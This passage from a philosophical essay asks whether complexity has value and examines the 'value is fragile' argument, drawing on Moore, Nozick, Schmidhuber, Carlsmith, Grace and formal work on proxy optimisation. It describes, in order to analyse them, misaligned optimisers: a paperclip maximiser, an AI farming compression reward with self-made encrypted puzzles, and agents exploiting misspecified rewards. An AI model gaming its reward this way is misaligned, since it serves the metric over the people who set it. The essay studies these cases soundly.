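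The condition in the table's last cell comes from an argument by Aaronson and colleagues about *sophistication*, a measure closely related to effective complexity. They show that a short program that uses random choices almost never produces a sophisticated object, because "a typical output of this program" is always a short theory of the result. If the laws of physics are short and the early universe was simple, the same applies to the Earth, whose best theory might be "the sort of planet these laws tend to produce". Working out what that theory describes would mean simulating billions of years of history. Aaronson and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the computing time a theory may use, which rules out this theory.

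Logical depth avoids this problem because it measures how long the simulation takes. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett imagines replacing every accident in the Earth's history with the output of a short, deterministic formula that imitates chance. He concludes that the objects in this substitute world would have very little Kolmogorov complexity but about the same depth as the real ones. Anyone who thinks the substitute Earth would be as good as the real one has a reason to prefer depth to Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of what matters.

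### Complexity over time

Entropy in a closed system keeps rising, but complexity seems to rise and then fall. When someone pours cream onto coffee, the cup is easy to describe at first, when the cream sits on top, and at the end, when the mixture is uniform. In between, swirls and tendrils make it harder to describe. The universe seems to follow the same course. It began as a smooth, hot plasma, it now contains galaxies and planets, and in about 10¹⁰⁰ years, when the last black holes have evaporated, it should be thin and featureless.

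Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette tried to measure this with a "coffee automaton", a square grid of cells with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the program swaps one cream particle with a neighbouring coffee particle. The researchers compressed a picture of the grid with an ordinary file compressor and used the size of the compressed file as an estimate of entropy. Then they blurred the picture by averaging nearby cells, sorted the averages into a few shades and compressed it again, to estimate how much structure remained without the random detail. They reported that the entropy estimate rose steadily, while the structure estimate rose to a peak and then fell.

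The second result was wrong. In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, the blog post that announced the paper, Aaronson explained that the probability theorist Brent Werness had found a serious error within days. A theorem from 2009 implies that this automaton never becomes very complex in the blurred sense. The peak probably came from rounding errors along the border between cream and coffee. The three had already proved that complexity stays low when the cream particles move independently, and it now appeared that letting them block one another changed little.

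The coffee automaton therefore illustrates what a rise and fall in complexity would look like, but is not an example of one. Aaronson maintained that the general idea survived, but it takes more than randomly jostling particles to produce complexity on the way to equilibrium. He suggested a tendril of cream whose tip wanders through the coffee and leaves a trail. In the comments, Carroll agreed that a simple model of a magnet is a good example. When the model is very cold, all its tiny magnets line up, and when it is hot, they point at random. At one temperature in between, they form patches of every size. In this model, however, complexity changes with temperature, not time.

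According to Bennett, a system deepens while it accumulates traces of its history and becomes shallow again once those traces have worn away. The paperclip maximiser would cut the complex period short by recycling its laboratories and records into clips long before they decayed, leaving a universe that was both simple and orderly. Someone who valued order for its own sake could think this universe better than the busy one it replaced, while someone who valued complexity would think it a disaster.

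### Beauty that nobody sees

Of the four measures, low entropy and high Kolmogorov complexity are the least promising as measures of value, since a crystal scores highest on the first and noise on the second. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, asked in the 1990s whether complexity is valuable at all. His *Measuring Complexity* (1994) compares a hot gas with the DNA of a California condor. Both take a great many bits to describe, but only the DNA is logically deep, so he thinks depth comes closer to measuring value than the number of bits does. Even if depth tracked value well, that would not show that anything deep is good in itself.

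The philosopher G. E. Moore gave the best-known argument that something can be good without anyone to experience it. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see. One is as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers and sunsets in perfect proportion, and the other is the ugliest world conceivable, a heap of filth. Moore thought it better for the beautiful world to exist than the ugly one. If he was right, beauty has some final value apart from anyone's experience of it, and Henry Sidgwick, whom he was answering, was wrong to tie all value to consciousness.

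This thought experiment is hard to carry out fairly, because a reader who imagines the mountains pictures them from some viewpoint, and may then prefer the beautiful world because it is pleasant to picture. Later in the same book, Moore himself judged the value of unseen beauty negligible compared with that of being conscious of beauty. He went further in *Ethics* (1912), where it seemed to him that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained both some feeling and some other form of consciousness.

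A commenter in *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* proposed a test whose answer is harder to bias, because there is nothing pleasant to picture. Two lifeless planets look like identical, unremarkable lumps of rock. One is rock all the way through. The other has replicas of every museum and library on Earth hidden deep inside, which nobody will ever find. One person replied that the second planet was better, but not by enough to be worth five dollars. Another said that it was no better, which fits an earlier view in the same exchange that a history without minds isn't worth caring about.

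The museum has far more depth and effective complexity than solid rock, so if either had much final value, the choice should have been easy. The willingness to choose the museum only when doing so requires no sacrifice fits Moore's 1903 position. Another participant reached a similar view by ranking values. They would prefer any universe with even a little flourishing life to a lifeless universe full of beauty, but might still prefer a pretty lifeless universe to an ugly one. Such a preference matters only when two universes are otherwise tied, which is rare.

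Even a tie-breaker might not favour the paperclips. The same participant was tempted to prefer a future without a paperclipper, partly because it might destroy beautiful rock formations and other lifeless things. Someone else asked whether majestic paperclip engineering couldn't be cool too. On Moore's early view, the optimiser's future has at most a trace of value, and possibly less than the planets had before it used them up. On his later view, it has no value unless some of the machines feel something.

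### Unity in diversity

Robert Nozick gave a more general account in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He proposed that the basic dimension of final value is *organic unity*, which is greater the more diverse the material is and the more tightly it is unified. A painting unites many colours and shapes in one composition, a scientific theory unites many observations under a few laws, and a living body unites more than a stone does. The strongest point in the theory's favour is that one property seems to explain why people rank all these things as they do.

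The two simplest cases are easy for Nozick's theory. Neither noise nor a crystal has much organic unity, because noise is diverse but not unified and a crystal is unified but not diverse. Organic unity is close to what effective complexity measures. The buried museum should have a lot of it, because a painting's composition is the same in the dark. Nozick's theory therefore gives the unseen collection more value than the people who answered the puzzle gave it.

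A torture device is the hardest case for Nozick's view that organic unity makes things valuable. A machine with a million parts could study each victim and adapt every torment to that person's fears. It would unite a great variety of knowledge and mechanism for a single purpose. A defender of Nozick can reply that this purpose, breaking up the unity of the victims' lives, counts heavily against the machine's value. But the machine could keep its victims sane, with coherent memories and a clear understanding of what is happening to them. Their suffering would then be more organised, and most people would think it worse. The obvious reason is how the suffering feels, which organic unity does not take into account.

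By Nozick's standard, the finished paperclips would score badly because they are all the same, but the industry that makes them would score very well. A galaxy of mines, shipyards and research stations directed at one end might be more tightly unified than any human civilisation, whose members pursue different ends. The building phase could even be better than a human-shaped future of the same size. Nozick's followers could accept that, or they could say that human lives contain further kinds of unity, such as the one between a person and someone they love. But the more the theory relies on love and understanding to get the right answer, the less of the value structure alone seems to explain.

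### Entropy as an evil

Luciano Floridi's *The Ethics of Information* (2013) extends moral concern to everything that exists. Floridi treats every entity, whether a person, a river or a file, as a bundle of information with some minimal worth that stronger claims can override. For him, the worst thing an agent can do is cause "entropy", meaning the destruction, corruption or impoverishment of such entities, not the quantity in physics. Under his principles, agents must not cause entropy, should prevent and remove it, and should help informational entities flourish.

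Floridi needs to distinguish his concept of entropy from the physical one. Every living body and factory gives off heat, which raises the total physical entropy of the universe. A theory that counted this increase as an evil would have to condemn ordinary activities such as cooking. With the distinction, Floridi can say that a library fire is bad because it destroys books.

His theory gives the buried museum considerable protection, since wrecking it would destroy a vast amount of organised information even if nobody ever noticed. A crystal has a minimal worth, and so does the torture device, but what the device does to its victims overrides any reason to preserve it. Pure noise is an awkward case because a recording of static is also an informational entity, yet it's difficult to see what would be lost if someone replaced it with different static.

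The value of the optimiser's future on Floridi's theory depends on whether minimal worth adds up. If one paperclip has a trillionth of the worth of a human life and the amounts add, 10⁵⁰ paperclips are worth 10³⁸ lives, and the maximiser has created an enormously valuable future. This odd conclusion doesn't follow if duplicates add little, because the maximiser has then replaced planets, organisms and archives with copies of one simple thing. The second reading fits Floridi's concern with impoverishment much better. It makes the optimiser's future a great loss, though still slightly better than nothingness.

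### The thermodynamic view

Effective accelerationism, a movement that favours faster technological progress, bases its view on thermodynamics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), one of its founding texts, which the physicist Guillaume Verdon and a co-author published under pseudonyms, holds that matter tends to organise itself into forms that are better at capturing free energy, the energy available to do work. It treats life, intelligence and markets as stages in this process, and says people should help the process along towards larger and smarter civilisations. It professes no special loyalty to biological life, so humanity's successors might be machines.

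The physical premise that dissipating energy produces self-organisation is not well settled. *Dissipation, Information, Computational Complexity and the Definition of Organization*, an older discussion, describes the idea as informal and beyond rigorous proof or refutation, largely for lack of a good definition of organisation. Bennett's later work offers a definition and suggests that energy isn't enough. The Sun is very far from equilibrium, but its hot, turbulent gas soon destroys nearly all traces of past events, such as where its sunspots were. The solid Earth, which gets its energy from the Sun, can preserve such traces. A flow of energy may be necessary for a planet like ours, but many places with such a flow don't become organised.

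The inference from what the universe tends to do to what people ought to do is even weaker. The universe also tends towards heat death, and nobody thinks that people should therefore hasten it. If the value lies in using energy, stars are much better than civilisations, since the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as all of humanity uses. Measuring power per kilogram instead would rank a lit match above a brain. A defender can say that the value described in the text lies in intelligence and civilisation, which need energy, and not in energy use itself. In that case, thermodynamics can explain at most how to get these things, and we still need another account of why they are good.

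The thermodynamic view gives no value to noise, crystals or buried museums, because they do nothing. It values a torture device by how much the device contributes to energy use or intelligence. If energy use is the standard, a maximiser that counts paperclips *ever made*, and so melts and reforges the same steel until the energy runs out, would score highly throughout. One whose goal was to make its finished clips last would score lower as it shut down its factories. The standard ranks the constant reforging of paperclips above a quiet garden world, which is a good reason to doubt it.

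### Basing morality on complexity

*Complexity based moral values*, a LessWrong post by a user called Dmytry, suggests that much of common-sense morality rests on an intuitive, poorly defined notion of complexity. Happiness seems worth having when it comes from rich experience in an intricate brain, but worthless when it comes from "wire, resistor, and battery". People are also more reluctant to eat animals with more complex behaviour. And two people who share nearly all their memories seem to count for less than two strangers, much as two similar documents compress into a smaller file than two different ones.

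One commenter objected that people want each other to be happy for specific reasons, which happen not to be simple, rather than for just any complex reason. The commenter contrasted delight in art with delight in whether the greatest common divisor of the numbers of red and black cars someone passed that morning is prime. Dmytry answered that the second pleasure is far simpler, since he could easily write a program to test the divisor but not one that sees as humans do. The commenter then proposed a hypothetical pill that would tie happiness to a mathematical function more complex than any human pleasure and unrelated to all of them. Few people would take it, so complexity alone can't be what they value in art.

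Another commenter compared complexity in morality to consistency in belief. True beliefs are consistent with each other, but someone who aims only at consistency may change a true belief to fit a false one. Similarly, humans value complex things, but the complexity is a result of what they value rather than a reason for it. Dmytry replied that consistency is still useful, since without it nobody could do mathematics or improve their beliefs. That seems right, and it makes complexity a helpful check on a moral theory, though not its goal.

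### What a machine would do with the goal

The difference matters in practice if someone gives a powerful machine complexity as its terminal goal. A machine told to maximise Kolmogorov complexity would fill the universe with noise. One reader of Dmytry's post noted that pursuing complexity at face value means pursuing entropy, and Dmytry agreed that the best way to improve a person would then be to heat them to the highest attainable temperature.

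More refined measures lead to stranger results. A machine built to maximise logical depth would gain nothing by making a second copy of anything. It would also need little space for the result because, as Bennett notes, a small fragment can carry evidence of an enormously long history. The machine might run one huge, pointless calculation until its energy ran out and leave the answer on a single disk. Ay and his co-authors prove that some strings have almost as much effective complexity as their length allows, but these strings needn't resemble novels or genomes. Aaronson and his co-authors report that the only known way to make strings with high sophistication, a related measure, uses an unusual mathematical trick, so the machine would fill its memory with strings of interest mainly to logicians.

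The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber avoids the first of these failures by proposing to reward a machine for *compression progress*, the number of bits it saves when it finds a better way to compress what it has observed. Suppose it has recorded 1,000 measurements of falling stones at 20 bits each, and then discovers the law that governs them. If the law and the small remaining errors take up only 2,000 bits, its reward is 18,000. Noise earns nothing because it has no law to find, and a crystal earns nothing more once the machine has noticed its pattern. The machine would therefore keep moving on to things it doesn't yet understand but could. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) quotes Schmidhuber's claim that such a drive can explain essential aspects of curiosity, art, science, music and jokes.

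At the Singularity Summit in 2009, Schmidhuber presented gains in compression as the best and most moral goal for an AI. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that science does let a machine compress its observations, but that the machine could gain much more compression by building a device that encrypts a long stream of identical digits with a secret key. The stream looks like noise until the device reveals the key, which lets the machine compress the whole record to almost nothing.

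The machine can make far more progress with the device than by studying genetics. When it learns the key to a stream of a trillion encrypted ones, it gains nearly a trillion bits of progress, though the key may be only 256 bits long. The human genome contains about six billion bits, so even a theory that explained every letter of it would yield less than 1/150 as much. The machine can also repeat the gain with a new key, whereas it can discover the laws of genetics only once.

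If Schmidhuber's defenders forbade the machine to make its own puzzles, they would need a way to separate worthwhile regularities from contrived ones, because a child's game, a crossword and much of pure mathematics are also puzzles that somebody made. Compression progress was supposed to make that distinction. Arbital's *Complexity of value* cites Schmidhuber's proposal as a cautionary example of a general mistake. People notice, for example, that freedom often promotes happiness, and conclude that a machine aiming at happiness would provide freedom. They forget to ask whether a powerful machine could produce happiness in some other way.

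Compression progress may still be useful for a narrower purpose. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, treat interestingness as a rule of thumb for identifying tasks or data likely to be worth further study. A system that pursues some other goal and uses such a rule to choose its next experiment has no reason to use the universe's energy to encrypt strings of ones.

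### Complexity as a condition and a sign

The measures of complexity that come closest to what people admire tend to depend on human choices or perception. Effective complexity requires someone to choose which features count as regularities. Aaronson and his co-authors raise the same worry about blurring a picture of coffee, since the result may reflect human eyesight more than the coffee's structure if the blur is chosen to match what people see. They answer that physics suggests natural choices, because particles affect their neighbours and observers see large features more easily than small ones. This is a good defence of the method for tracking structure in physics, but it doesn't show that the structure would matter in a universe with nobody to observe it or be affected by it.

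Complexity still matters a great deal to whether a future is good. Every known mind depends on an intricate physical structure, and it is hard to see how a block of steel could remember or want anything. A friendship needs two people with different histories, and an artistic tradition needs artists who can depart from what came before. These are reasons to think a very simple universe would lack most of what is valuable, whatever turns out to have final value.

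Complexity can also be evidence of life or thought. A deep object found on a distant planet would be a reason to suspect that something had evolved or thought there, though a lifeless process might have produced it. By the same reasoning, minds and achievements are more likely to exist in the maximiser's building phase, with the research and engineering that Arun expects, than in the finished clips. If nothing in that industry had experiences or interests, or achieved anything worthwhile, its complexity would add little more value than the museum adds to the dead planet.

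## The argument that value is fragile

Even if complexity has no value of its own, a good future might need many particular things at once, and a process with one simple goal would be unlikely to supply them all. Yudkowsky made this case in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claimed that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that steer it derive, reliably and in detail, from human morals and from the standards by which people revise them. He didn't set the argument out step by step, and said that a full defence would draw on about three quarters of his posts at the blog Overcoming Bias. Its main premises seem to be these:

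1. Humans value many different things for their own sake, and these values don't reduce to one another or to a simple rule.
2. A few of these values are so important that a future without just one of them would be worth almost nothing.
3. Other minds will not come to hold human values by default.
4. A powerful optimiser gets rid of whatever its goal leaves out, unless keeping it helps to achieve the goal.

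If all four are true, an optimiser whose goal captures most human values but not all of them could still ruin the future. The case against the paperclip maximiser doesn't depend on any single loss being ruinous, because its goal leaves out everything that people value and its universe would end up containing almost none of it. Whether a single loss can be ruinous matters for machines that come close to human values, and for deciding whether the science the maximiser does along the way counts in its favour.

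### Whether human values are many

The moral philosopher William Frankena listed things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake, including consciousness, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, justice, achievement, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. Arbital uses the list to argue that human values are complex. Some of the items help bring about others. Friendship often brings pleasure, for example, but it isn't merely a means to pleasure, since most people would refuse to replace all their friends with a drug that felt slightly better.

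Even one item can take a long time to explain. In an example on Arbital, someone tries to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and later a human living in a perfect simulation. Each suggestion fits what the person has said so far but reveals something they hadn't thought to mention, such as that the human's friends should be real.

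Factual reasoning seems to be different. Natural selection made our ancestors good at finding fruit and avoiding snakes, and the same abilities later let people work out general relativity, presumably because a few principles of reasoning apply to all factual questions. According to Arbital, morality has no simple core of this kind. If so, a machine that answers a varied set of moral questions well could still go badly wrong on the next one.

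Arbital also offers a counting argument. Fewer than one in 10²⁴ strings of 1,000 bytes have a description at least ten bytes shorter, so any proposal to compress human values into a single principle should start with very low odds. This argument depends on human values being like a string picked at random. An astronomer's table of planetary positions also looks long and miscellaneous, but the law of gravity compresses nearly all of it. The dispute is about whether human values have a similar law behind them.

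Dai's alien, who wanted orgasmium far more than anything else, still had values as complex as a human's. A more radical doubt is whether human values are complex at all. People may be mistaken about which of their reactions are values. Someone who often wishes they got bored less easily might decide that boredom is only an inconvenient habit. They might also find that they dislike the thought of everyone enjoying the same thing for ever only because they want to look like a person who enjoys a challenge. If people rejected nearly everything on Frankena's list after reflecting like this, they might be left with a simple value.

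One reply is that holding a value often motivates a person to keep it. A mother who loves her children won't willingly reason her way out of loving them. But a prejudice can have the same effect, and that doesn't justify keeping it. Another reply is that the brain holds an enormous amount of detail, and it would be a strange coincidence if all of it amounted to one rule. But some of this detail clearly isn't a value, like the involuntary swearing of some people with Tourette syndrome, and nobody has a reliable way to tell how much of the rest is.

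The best reply is that even the simplest moral theories leave many questions open. A person who cares only about pleasure has to decide which physical processes count as pleasure, whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice, and whether to aim for the highest total or the highest average. Two hedonists who differ on just one of these points could want very different universes. So even people whose values are simple in outline probably can't give a short, exact description of a good future, though this doesn't show that everyone must care about everything on Frankena's list.

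Reflection may also lead different people to different conclusions. Someone who starts out suspicious of their more complicated attachments will probably discard more of them than someone determined to keep them. But hardly anyone expects to conclude, after long thought, that only paperclips matter.

### Three futures with one thing missing

To show that a single omission can be ruinous, Yudkowsky describes three minds that have almost all human values.

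The first lacks boredom, the desire not to keep doing the same thing. It finds one highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time, as far out into space as it can reach.

Another mind has the right feelings but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, met the perfect lover and helped a friend, but has done none of these things.

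The third cares about everything except subjective experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

He doesn't think every value is this important, and writes that "not every single blow will shatter all value". Frankena's list supports him. A future in which nobody cared about reputation would be at most a little worse. A future without consciousness, however, would also lack much of the rest of the list, since nobody could feel pleasure, love a friend or take pride in an achievement.

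Much of what people value therefore depends on experience, and the case without it is the most convincing of the three. People disagree about the other two, endless repetition of the best experience and bliss that has no contact with reality. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a fair number of humans, including some of his friends, accept such futures. To them, these futures wouldn't be worthless and might be close to ideal.

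### Adding and multiplying

Whether one omission ruins a future depends on how the values combine. Suppose a future gets a score from 0 to 1 on each of ten dimensions, such as knowledge, freedom and experience. An additive model averages the scores, while a multiplicative model takes their product. A third possibility is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product.

| Scores on the ten dimensions | Average | Product | Geometric mean |
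|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 1, one at 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| All ten at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.8 |

The product makes value fragile in two ways. A zero on any dimension makes the total zero, and modest shortfalls compound, so a future that does fairly well on every dimension loses 89% of its value. The geometric mean keeps the first kind of fragility without the second. If every other dimension is perfect, one dimension has to drop to one part in ten billion for the mean to fall to 0.1. Someone can therefore believe that a future without experience is worthless and still deny that every small mistake is a disaster.

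Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't require all the values to multiply. Let E be the score for experience and A the average of the other nine scores, and let

value = E × A.

A future without experience is then worth 0, while one that is perfect except for having no good reputations is worth 8/9. This formula fits his remark that only some losses would destroy all value, and it is more believable than a plain sum or a plain product.

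The same choice affects the value of the maximiser's building phase. Suppose this phase scores 0.5 for knowledge and 0.5 for achievement because of its research and engineering, and 0 on the other eight dimensions because nothing in it feels anything. The additive model gives it a value of 0.1, a tenth of the ideal, while the formula that multiplies by experience gives it 0. Anyone who praises the maximiser's science but doubts that its machines are conscious is relying on something like the additive model.

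### Whether other minds would share these values

Yudkowsky argues that boredom is useful to a maximiser only while new experiments help it achieve its goal, as in the earlier rule for when to stop exploring. Humans evolved a dislike of monotony that they feel whether or not novelty helps, but a designed mind need not have anything similar, however intelligent it is.

His premise is less certain for other products of evolution. Suppose that humans die out, and octopuses evolve into an intelligent species with its own music and science. Something like pleasure and pain might easily evolve again, so these creatures could have lives that go well or badly for them. Their goals would not come from human morals, but it is hard to believe that their civilisation would be worth no more than a heap of paperclips. Some people say that it would contain nothing of value because no humans would be left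 to value it, but the same reasoning would apply to a galaxy of happy beings who had never heard of humans.

The claim that every future without human inheritance would contain "almost nothing of worth" therefore seems too strong. Yudkowsky himself does not object to minds utterly unlike ours, although he thinks that only a future guided by human values is likely to contain a wonderful variety of them. A maximiser with one simple goal has no such evolutionary history, so the octopuses are no reason to expect it to share anything with us.

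### Optimising for part of what matters

A goal may leave something out without being hostile to it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a mathematical account of why the omitted thing may suffer anyway. Their model has five parts:

1. The state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, one for each attribute that a human cares about. More of any attribute is always better.
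2. The human's utility, *U*, is a continuous function of all *L* attributes.
3. A continuous function *C* represents limited resources. A state is possible only if C ≤ 0, and more of any attribute always raises *C*. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't fall.
4. The human gives a robot a *proxy*, a goal that mentions fewer than *L* of the attributes.
5. The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go, or rises without limit.

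If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and so score higher. The world would therefore not yet be in its final state.

This isn't always a disaster, because the gains might outweigh the losses. The main theorem gives the conditions under which they can't. For every level of utility *u*, the set of possible states in which the human has at least *u* must be *compact*, which here means that it doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. When this condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy that rewards more of what it mentions can leave the human's utility at or below any given level, provided that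 the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, without compactness, at least one incomplete proxy does not guarantee this result.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four. The system starts with high diversity and wellbeing, but its proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Utility rises at first, then falls below its starting level. The same happens when the proxy is any other pair of the four attributes.

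So strong optimisation can be costly even when values simply add up. How costly depends on the floor. Suppose that a person cares about output and comfort, that *s* units of either are worth 1 − e⁻ˢ, and that the two amounts can't total more than 10. The best plan is five units of each, worth about 1.99 altogether. A robot told to maximise output alone drives comfort to its floor:

| Lowest possible comfort | Final output | Total utility |
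|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| −5 | 15 | −146 |
| −10 | 20 | −22,024 |

If comfort can't fall below zero, the person loses about half the possible value, as one would expect from losing one of two goods. The catastrophe comes from letting comfort fall far below zero, where it represents something like pain. A maximiser that takes people apart for their atoms reduces their comfort to zero, since nobody is left to feel anything. It would make the future's value negative only if it had a use for minds that suffer. The theorem supports the claim that an optimiser tends to remove what its goal omits, but whether the result is worse than an empty universe depends on facts outside the model.

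The result also depends heavily on the resource constraint. In the model, all attributes compete for the same resources, so the robot always gains by cutting those its proxy omits. A real maximiser would keep some omitted things, such as scientific knowledge, for as long as they helped it make more paperclips.

The model also shows two ways to avoid the loss. If the robot can raise its proxy while holding every omitted attribute constant, utility rises with the proxy. If it can't, people can let it work briefly on whatever they currently value most, given the resources each thing uses, and then revise the goal. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. In the model, combining both methods leads to the best possible state. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among several that discuss limiting a system's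 power to optimise as another way to reduce the danger. All of these remedies apply only while people can still change the goal or restrain the machine, which they couldn't do if a maximiser already controlled the future.

A goal can go wrong by including too much as well as too little. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) presents a result about goals that give a small reward for something that is only a means. Suppose an agent gets a million points for each project it completes, but each project occupies it for a billion steps, an average of 0.001 points per step. Its designers mistakenly add 0.01 points for every step it spends preparing. The agent now scores best by preparing for ever and completing nothing. It achieves none of what its designers wanted, even though completing a project still earns a hundred million times as many points as a step of preparation.

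### How small a mistake could ruin the future

These results concern particular models. Carlsmith says the closest thing he has seen to a general argument for fragility is *extremal Goodhart*, a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being useful once people make it a target. Two ways of scoring outcomes may agree closely over the familiar range. Exam results and learning, for example, usually rise together. But a powerful optimiser searches a vastly larger range, and the highest exam results come from giving every pupil the answers. If the two scores are unrelated at the extremes, knowing that an outcome has the highest possible score on one doesn't help us predict its score on the other. We should then expect the outcome to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which has no value.

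As Carlsmith notes, someone who makes this argument still has to explain when and why the two scores diverge. They don't always diverge, since a person who wants the largest possible circle and one who wants the largest possible circumference will agree at every scale. So the argument makes fragility plausible for goals that track human values only under ordinary conditions, but not for every goal that differs slightly from those values.

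Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher cited by Carlsmith, also objects that Yudkowsky's three cases are all very specific ways of being slightly wrong. Each removes something vital and leaves the rest intact, and she sees no obvious reason why real mistakes should take this form. Arbital's version has the same feature. In it, an AI with only 950 of the 1,000 bytes needed to define worthwhile happiness exactly might produce 0% of the value instead of 95%, because the missing bytes could be the part that requires a conscious observer.

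How likely this is depends on how many parts are vital and how many go missing. Suppose that the definition consists of 20 clauses of 50 bytes, three of them vital, and that each of the other clauses is worth 5%. An AI that loses one clause at random keeps 95% of the value 17 times out of 20, and loses all of it the other three times. If it loses five clauses at random, the chance that all three vital ones survive is about 40%. Grace is right that a single random error would usually be harmless here, but five would more likely than not destroy all the value.

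Grace also pointed to computer-generated faces. A human face is intricate, and a face without a nose would be badly wrong, but a program that has learned from many photographs rarely leaves out the nose. Perhaps an AI could learn human values in the same way, without anyone having to write them down. Her critics answer that such a program produces typical faces and doesn't search for the best possible one. A powerful optimiser that searched every possible image for the one that scored highest as a face might well choose something no human would recognise. The faces are good evidence that a machine can learn a complicated concept from examples, but much weaker evidence that the learned concept would still match the human one under hard optimisation.

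Another difficulty is that "slightly wrong" has no fixed meaning. Two goals that seem nearly the same to a person may be far apart in a machine's representation of the world, and vice versa. A description of a good life that leaves out consciousness may be missing only one sentence, but most people would say it omits the most important thing. The harm also depends on how strongly the goal is optimised. An assistant with a slightly distorted idea of helpfulness may do little harm while answering ordinary requests, but a great deal if it rearranges galaxies to be as helpful as possible.

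The paperclip example may overstate how inevitable hard optimisation is. The maximiser wants only one kind of thing, always wants more of it, and cares equally about every future century. Another AI might get 99% of what it wants from a single planet and have little use for the rest of the universe. Its builders might also find a way to make it stop at "good enough". Grace adds that an AI could gain influence gradually, so that the outcome depends on whether people can correct its mistakes faster than its power grows. These are good reasons not to treat every imperfect AI as a paperclip maximiser, though they don't help if an AI has already turned out to be one.

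### Human values under the same pressure

The extremal Goodhart argument, as Carlsmith states it, doesn't require any minimum difference between two goals, so it should also apply to other humans, whose values differ slightly from one's own. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agrees about most practical matters with a negative utilitarian, who wants only to reduce suffering. But given unlimited power, the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarian might prefer it to be empty. Classical utilitarians could also split into factions with slightly different ideas of the best kind of pleasure, each regarding the others' ideal universe as mostly wasted. Selfish people agree even less, since each wants good things for themselves.

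Carlsmith applies the reasoning to changes within a single person. Reading a book or falling in love can change what someone cares about. If any such change destroys nearly all value, that person should distrust their own future self and want to become dictator of the universe immediately. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he thinks a great many humans would produce something far better than paperclips. But he thinks anyone who relies on the general argument has to explain where it stops applying.

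The usual explanation is that humans would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. This combines two separate questions. One is whether people who start with slightly different values would end up with the same ones. The other is whether any remaining differences would matter under strong optimisation. People could converge completely even if value were extremely fragile, and if it were robust, continued disagreement might not do much harm. Carlsmith calls the hope of convergence a strong, convenient and so far undefended empirical hypothesis. Some people also hope that selfish wishes would be satisfied quickly, leaving most of the universe for more generous purposes, but an AI's odd wishes might then be satisfied quickly too.

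Dividing power among many agents doesn't obviously solve the problem. Agents that can make binding agreements may do better by pooling their goals than by fighting, and might then act much like one agent with a blended goal. Anyone whose values were left out of that goal would have little reason to expect a good result.

There are two ways to respond to Carlsmith's challenge. One is to accept that value really is this fragile. Different people then have different ideal futures, and one person's ideal scores close to zero by the standards of many others. The other is to say that humans have similar enough values that one person's ideal future would still be good by the standards of others. Some difference in values is then safe, and an AI whose values differ from ours by no more than that might also produce a good future. The second response is more believable, since most people would be glad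 to live in many worlds designed by somebody else. It weakens the inference from "not exactly human" to "worthless", although a paperclip maximiser's values would still be far too different from ours.

### Why the best futures may be a narrow target

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend a related claim in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series on how good the long-term future could be. They ask how many of the futures open to humanity would come near the best if nobody made a serious effort to find out what was best and bring it about.

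They set the value of extinction without any morally valuable successor at 0 and that of the *best feasible future* at 1. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A *mostly-great* future is worth more than 0.5, so it is better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. They call a future worth more than 0.9 *eutopia*.

A rich and free society could fail these tests, though most people would expect it to pass. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people, who live on Earth or beyond it and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended and animals barely suffer. But this society might own digital minds as if they were any other software, or spread to one star when it could have reached billions. It might fill the future with near-identical lives when variety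 matters, or misjudge what makes a life go well. Its members might not notice these mistakes, because they would have what they wanted.

To show how such flaws could combine, the essay treats the value of a future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03. The essay defines the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile, but the score it gives, about 0.48, is for the 99.9th. The score at the 99.99th is about 0.64, and only about 0.6% of futures reach half of that. If the five factors were added instead of multiplied, about 62% of futures would reach half the value of the best feasible future.

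The result also depends on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably do better on other moral questions too. If all five factors always took the same value, about 13% of futures would be mostly great, over 20 times as many as when the factors are independent. The model also leaves out negative values, even though a future that spread intense suffering through space could be far worse than extinction. It is therefore useful for illustrating how flaws might compound, but not for estimating the odds of a mostly great future.

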